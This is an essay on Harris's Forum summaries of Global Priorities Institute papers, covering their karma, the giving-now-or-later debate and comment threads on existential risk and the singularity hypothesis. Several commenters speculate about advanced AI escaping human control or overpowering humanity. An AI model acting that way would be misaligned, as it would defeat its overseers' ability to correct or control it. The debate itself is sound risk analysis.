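| Are we living at the hinge of history? | 70, 4 | – | MacAskill's own post (2019): 211, 147 |
| Longtermist institutional reform | 42, 3 | – | – |
| When should an effective altruist donate? | 45, 7 | 3, 0 | – |
| High risk, low reward | 69, 17 | 32, 3 | Thorstad's own post (2022): 182, 67 |
| Simulation expectation | 10, 0 | 12, 0 | – |
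| The scope of longtermism | 52, 4 | 4, 0 | – |
| In defence of fanaticism | 29, 1 | 13, 0 | Varley's summary: 30, 3 |
| Against the singularity hypothesis | 47, 16 | – | Varley's summary: 65, 10 |

The gap between 52 and 4 for "The scope of longtermism" probably has little to do with Harris's writing. More than a dozen of GPI's older abstract posts have exactly three points and no comments, and one is dated October 2017, before GPI existed. GPI may well have uploaded these posts in a batch and set the dates by hand, in which case hardly anyone would have seen them as new posts.

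It is fairer to compare posts from the same year. The Forum lists thirteen posts from 2023 in which GPI shared a paper without calling the post a summary. Their median karma is 33, compared with about 48 for Harris's six summaries from that year. Summaries may have earned some extra votes, but the papers were different, and a few popular topics could explain the gap.

Timing also matters a lot. Malde's first set of mini summaries got 98 points in November 2022, and his second set, in the same format, got 33 in May 2024. Southan's summary of "The weight of suffering" got 24 points that month, half of what the abstract got the previous August. Varley covered the singularity paper eight weeks before Harris did, so some of Harris's potential voters had already read about it. Thorstad's twenty-minute post under his own name got 182 points, which at least suggests that length doesn't put Forum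 voters off. These scores don't show how many people read the posts, and neither GPI nor the Forum seems to have published readership figures for them.

### Giving now or later

The comments are more informative than the votes, and the ones on donating are a good example. *When should an effective altruist donate?* (MacAskill 2019) considers whether a donor might do more good by investing money and giving it away later. Many people find this surprising, even though nobody thinks an altruistic 18-year-old should skip university to start helping at once. If $100 grows at 5% a year, it becomes about $163 after ten years. Waiting is then better if a dollar in ten years does more than about 61% as much good as a dollar today.

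Harris goes through the six considerations that MacAskill thinks should settle the matter:

- **Special relationships.** We may owe a little more to people alive now than to future people, as we do to family and friends. This favours giving now.
- **Changing opportunities.** Other donors will fund the best projects as the world gets richer, but researchers will also discover new ones. Bed nets are among the best ways to fight malaria today, and gene drives (engineered genes that spread through a wild population) might one day eradicate it cheaply. MacAskill tentatively thinks opportunities are getting worse.
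- **Better knowledge.** Trials and charity evaluators keep improving our ability to tell which projects work. This favours waiting.
- **Value changes.** We should trust our future values if they come from careful reflection. We should be more suspicious if we get rich and then decide that rich people needn't give.
- **Movement growth.** A donation that recruits other donors is itself an investment, and it may have a better return than the stock market.
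- **Amount of money.** Other things being equal, donors should give when they can give the most. That depends on tax, investment returns and whether they trust themselves to go through with it.

One reader called the summary "super accessible" and said they would never have read the paper. GPI wanted to reach readers like this, although this is only one comment. Another reader wanted the section on how much to donate to discuss people's jobs, but MacAskill asks there when a donor can give the most and leaves aside what share of income anyone should give. The section's heading, which comes from his paper, is easy to misread this way.

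A third reader pointed out that the paper dated from September 2019. That was before ChatGPT and the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which changed many people's views about funding and movement growth. To illustrate movement growth, Harris writes that Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge at least 10% of their income, "estimates" that each dollar it receives leads to $100 for its top charities. The same reader found that the $100 came from a 2015 evaluation and that the organisation's newer estimate was $30.

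Harris replied in a comment that a summary must reflect its paper. He added the year to the Forum version and said he planned to deal with the figure soon. He doesn't seem to have done so, since his Forum post still gave $100 in September 2026. As of June 2025, the copy on GPI's website had neither the year in its opening line nor the new figure.

Harris's principle suits MacAskill's arguments, but it doesn't justify the present tense in "estimates". Harris could have written that Giving What We Can estimated $100 in 2015 and put the newer number in the footnote, where he already gives a lower bound of $6. The reader made a more important point in brackets, which was that both estimates are averages. An organisation can have raised an average of $30 for every dollar spent even if the next dollar would raise almost nothing, and someone deciding whether to donate needs to know what the next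 dollar would raise.

### AI and the time of perils

The longest argument under "High risk, low reward" was about something Thorstad had left out. It began with a comment from a user called Larks, who also asked about Harris's wording.

In his summary, Harris writes that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly valuable only under "a much more powerful assumption", the time of perils, which combines the weaker assumptions he has already discussed, including that our actions have lasting effects on risk. Larks didn't see why the time of perils was stronger, and nobody answered the query. Larks argued that we could get through the dangerous period without changing the risk in later centuries, especially if that risk was going to be very low anyway. Larks was right. On the time of perils hypothesis, later risk falls by itself, which is why surviving this century is worth so much. The assumption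 has a powerful effect on the calculation, but it doesn't include the others.

Larks's other complaint was that the paper attacked a strawman. Larks thought most people believe in the time of perils mainly because a sufficiently capable AI might put civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every later risk. But Thorstad sets this possibility aside in a footnote, saying that it raises questions too difficult for one paper. Harris should have mentioned the footnote. His readers learn that Thorstad rejects three arguments for the hypothesis but not that he declined to discuss a fourth.

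The commenter titotal defended Thorstad, arguing that a paper should be about one thing. He said the important result was that the astronomical value of reducing risk depends on the time of perils hypothesis, which many people had not realised. Larks replied that this would have been a reasonable paper, but that Thorstad instead spent about fourteen pages arguing against the hypothesis and then wrote as if he had refuted it. Larks also quoted Harris's conclusion that we probably don't live in the time of perils. titotal still thought the AI argument was badly unproven, but agreed that it deserved more than a footnote.

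Another reader, Jeremy Gillen, thought that building AI with the right goals should permanently reduce the other risks. titotal replied that permanently halving a 20% risk would only raise the value of the future from 4v to 9v, where v is the value of one century. Wei Dai then asked what could cause a 10% risk of extinction in every century forever. An advanced civilisation could build defences against every known threat, and eventually there would be no new technology to surprise it. A permanent 10% risk would need a threat that was impossible or too expensive to defend against. Wei Dai put the chance that such a threat exists at perhaps 20%.

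That is a serious objection, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the risk stays at 10% per century and an 80% chance that it is only 0.1%. The future is worth 9v in the first case and 999v in the second, or about 800v on average. Putting the average of the two risks into the simple model would give only 47v. Uncertainty about long-run risk therefore greatly increases the expected value of the future, because the future would last so long if the risk were low.

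But the calculation assumes that safety arrives straight away. If twenty centuries of 20% risk per century come first, humanity has about a 1% chance of reaching the safe period, and nearly all of the 800v disappears. So Wei Dai's argument also depends on the defences coming soon, and AI is the most obvious way that could happen. Gerald Monroe, a software engineer working in AI, had already suggested that AI might instead be the permanent threat, since in every century it could escape the control of people less intelligent than it is. Thorstad didn't take part in the discussion.

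### "Against the singularity hypothesis"

Thorstad did reply to readers eight months later, under the summary of his paper on AI, where the Forum lists him as a co-author of the post. The singularity hypothesis is that AI will learn to improve itself, each improvement will make the next one easier, and AI will soon be many times more intelligent than any human. Harris's summary opens with Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence and then gives four reasons for doubt:

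- **Low-hanging fruit.** People make the easy discoveries first. Chip makers kept doubling hardware capacity every two years or so between 1971 and 2014, but by one estimate the productivity of their research fell eighteen-fold, and they needed vastly more money and staff to keep going.
- **Bottlenecks.** AI progress depends on many components, and one that is hard to speed up can hold back the rest.
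- **Constraints.** Squeezing more transistors into the same space gets more expensive, uses a lot of energy and eventually runs into physical limits.
- **Sublinear growth.** In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential improvements in hardware have brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and computers have not become 33 million times more intelligent.

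Harris then covers two opposing arguments. The philosopher David Chalmers points out that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet he designed the computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is one case from one moment in history, and that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and still didn't design a computer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom claims that roughly constant design effort has doubled the capacity of computer systems every 18 months. Thorstad replies that the effort was rising fast.

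Jaime Sevilla, of the research group Epoch AI, said he had read only the summary. He thought Thorstad had conflated a very fast takeoff with a slower one that still accelerates. He cited work by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu showing that growth can accelerate without limit even when new ideas get much harder to find.

If each doubling of AI ability takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, but also doubles the amount of research AI systems do in a year, then each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. If the first takes two years, all the later ones, however many there are, happen within the following six. If each doubling instead needed three times as much research as the last, progress would slow down. We can't tell from diminishing returns alone whether progress will speed up or slow down.

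Thorstad agreed that diminishing returns were not decisive. He had listed them as one of five reasons for scepticism, and he wanted an argument strong enough to outweigh all five. Sevilla answered that standard models of economic growth provided such an argument, if AI can replace most human work and the economy can turn its output into more AI workers. He added that growth had accelerated for most of human history and that China's economy had grown 10% a year in the 2000s.

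In a sharper second reply, Thorstad wrote that his paper was about a technological singularity and that Sevilla's institute should take its economics to leading economics journals. He also said that steady growth of 10% a year is exponential and so isn't accelerating, and that it was "deeply misleading" to describe accelerating growth as the historical norm. He was right about China, but Ryan Greenblatt objected that growth rates have risen over the long run, and Thorstad himself had accepted that humanity moved from slower to faster growth. Matthew Barnett questioned the distinction between the two kinds of singularity, since economists generally regard new technology as the main cause of long-run growth. The distinction also doesn't answer Sevilla's first point, because the example above involves only AI systems doing AI research, not an economy.

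Harris also joined the discussion, arguing for a position instead of reporting one. He doubted that faster economic growth would create much risk of extinction, because AI could do most human jobs without being able to overpower us. He suspected that people were arguing about two different hypotheses, one about AI doing useful work and the other about AI defeating humanity. Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed an intermediate hypothesis, that the economy will grow more than tenfold in a decade, or more than about 26% a year. Harris's distinction is useful for thinking about risk, but neither of his hypotheses covers how quickly AI will improve, which was Sevilla's subject.

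Harris could have prevented some of this confusion. *Against the singularity hypothesis* defines the hypothesis by a sustained period of accelerating growth in the general intelligence of machines. To show how demanding this is, Thorstad notes that a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% annual growth, twenty years with doubling every two years, and less than 18 months on Bostrom's model. In a footnote, he distinguishes the hypothesis from weaker economic claims, which he says deserve serious consideration. Harris reports the speed but leaves out the definition and the footnote.

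Varley's summary does include the definition, and one discussion under it was about the word "sustained". A reader asked why an intelligence explosion would have to last more than a few days. Someone, apparently Thorstad, replied that a short burst would be like population growth since 1800, which was impressive but not a break in history. The reader answered that the break comes when humans stop being the most intelligent agents and lose control of their future. If so, the growth needs to last only long enough for AI to become much more intelligent than humans, which is much less than Thorstad requires.

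RobertM made a different argument against the hypothesis's critics. Humans must be close to the least intelligent beings that could design something smarter than themselves, he argued, so there is no reason to expect progress to stop near our level. He added that bottlenecks had not stopped AI systems from becoming superhuman at chess and Go, and asked what evidence, short of the explosion itself, would convince Thorstad. These are good reasons to think that AI can go far beyond us, but they are weaker evidence about how fast. calebp's objection to the bottleneck argument addresses speed more directly. Developers who are short of data, calebp argued, can find algorithms that need less of it or use more computing power to generate some, so a shortage of one input needn't stall overall progress.

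### The quieter threads

Under "The scope of longtermism", Artūrs Kaņepājs wrote that effective altruists already accept most of Thorstad's concerns, which is why they concentrate on extinction and other permanent changes. He argued that once humanity is extinct, no precise forecast of what happens next is needed. Another commenter, tobytrem, agreed but thought the paper was still useful for finding out whether longtermism recommends anything besides avoiding such outcomes. A third commenter asked whether Thorstad's argument was the same as the "cluelessness" objection, that we can't know the long-run effects of what we do, but got no reply.

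In the best comment on "Longtermist institutional reform", Science Dogood warned that interest groups could take over the new institutions. He or she said that American environmental impact statements now harm the environment by delaying clean infrastructure. Posterity impact statements could backfire in the same way. John and MacAskill use environmental statements as their model, so the objection deserved an answer from one of them, but neither appears in the thread.

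Thorstad is the only one of the five authors known to have commented publicly on a summary by Harris. MacAskill, John, Thomas and Wilkinson may have checked drafts or thanked Harris privately.

Later uses are just as scarce. A podcast episode released after GPI closed, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, has show notes that link to dozens of sources, including a Forum post with the same title as Harris's singularity summary. The Nonlinear Library made an audio version of "The scope of longtermism", but it did this for many Forum posts, so the recording is weak evidence of demand. No course or reading list is known to use any of Harris's summaries. On two of the summaries, the latest dated comments are automated notices from the Unjournal, which publishes expert evaluations of research. The notices, from August 2025 and February 2026, are about other people's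 papers that Harris had cited.
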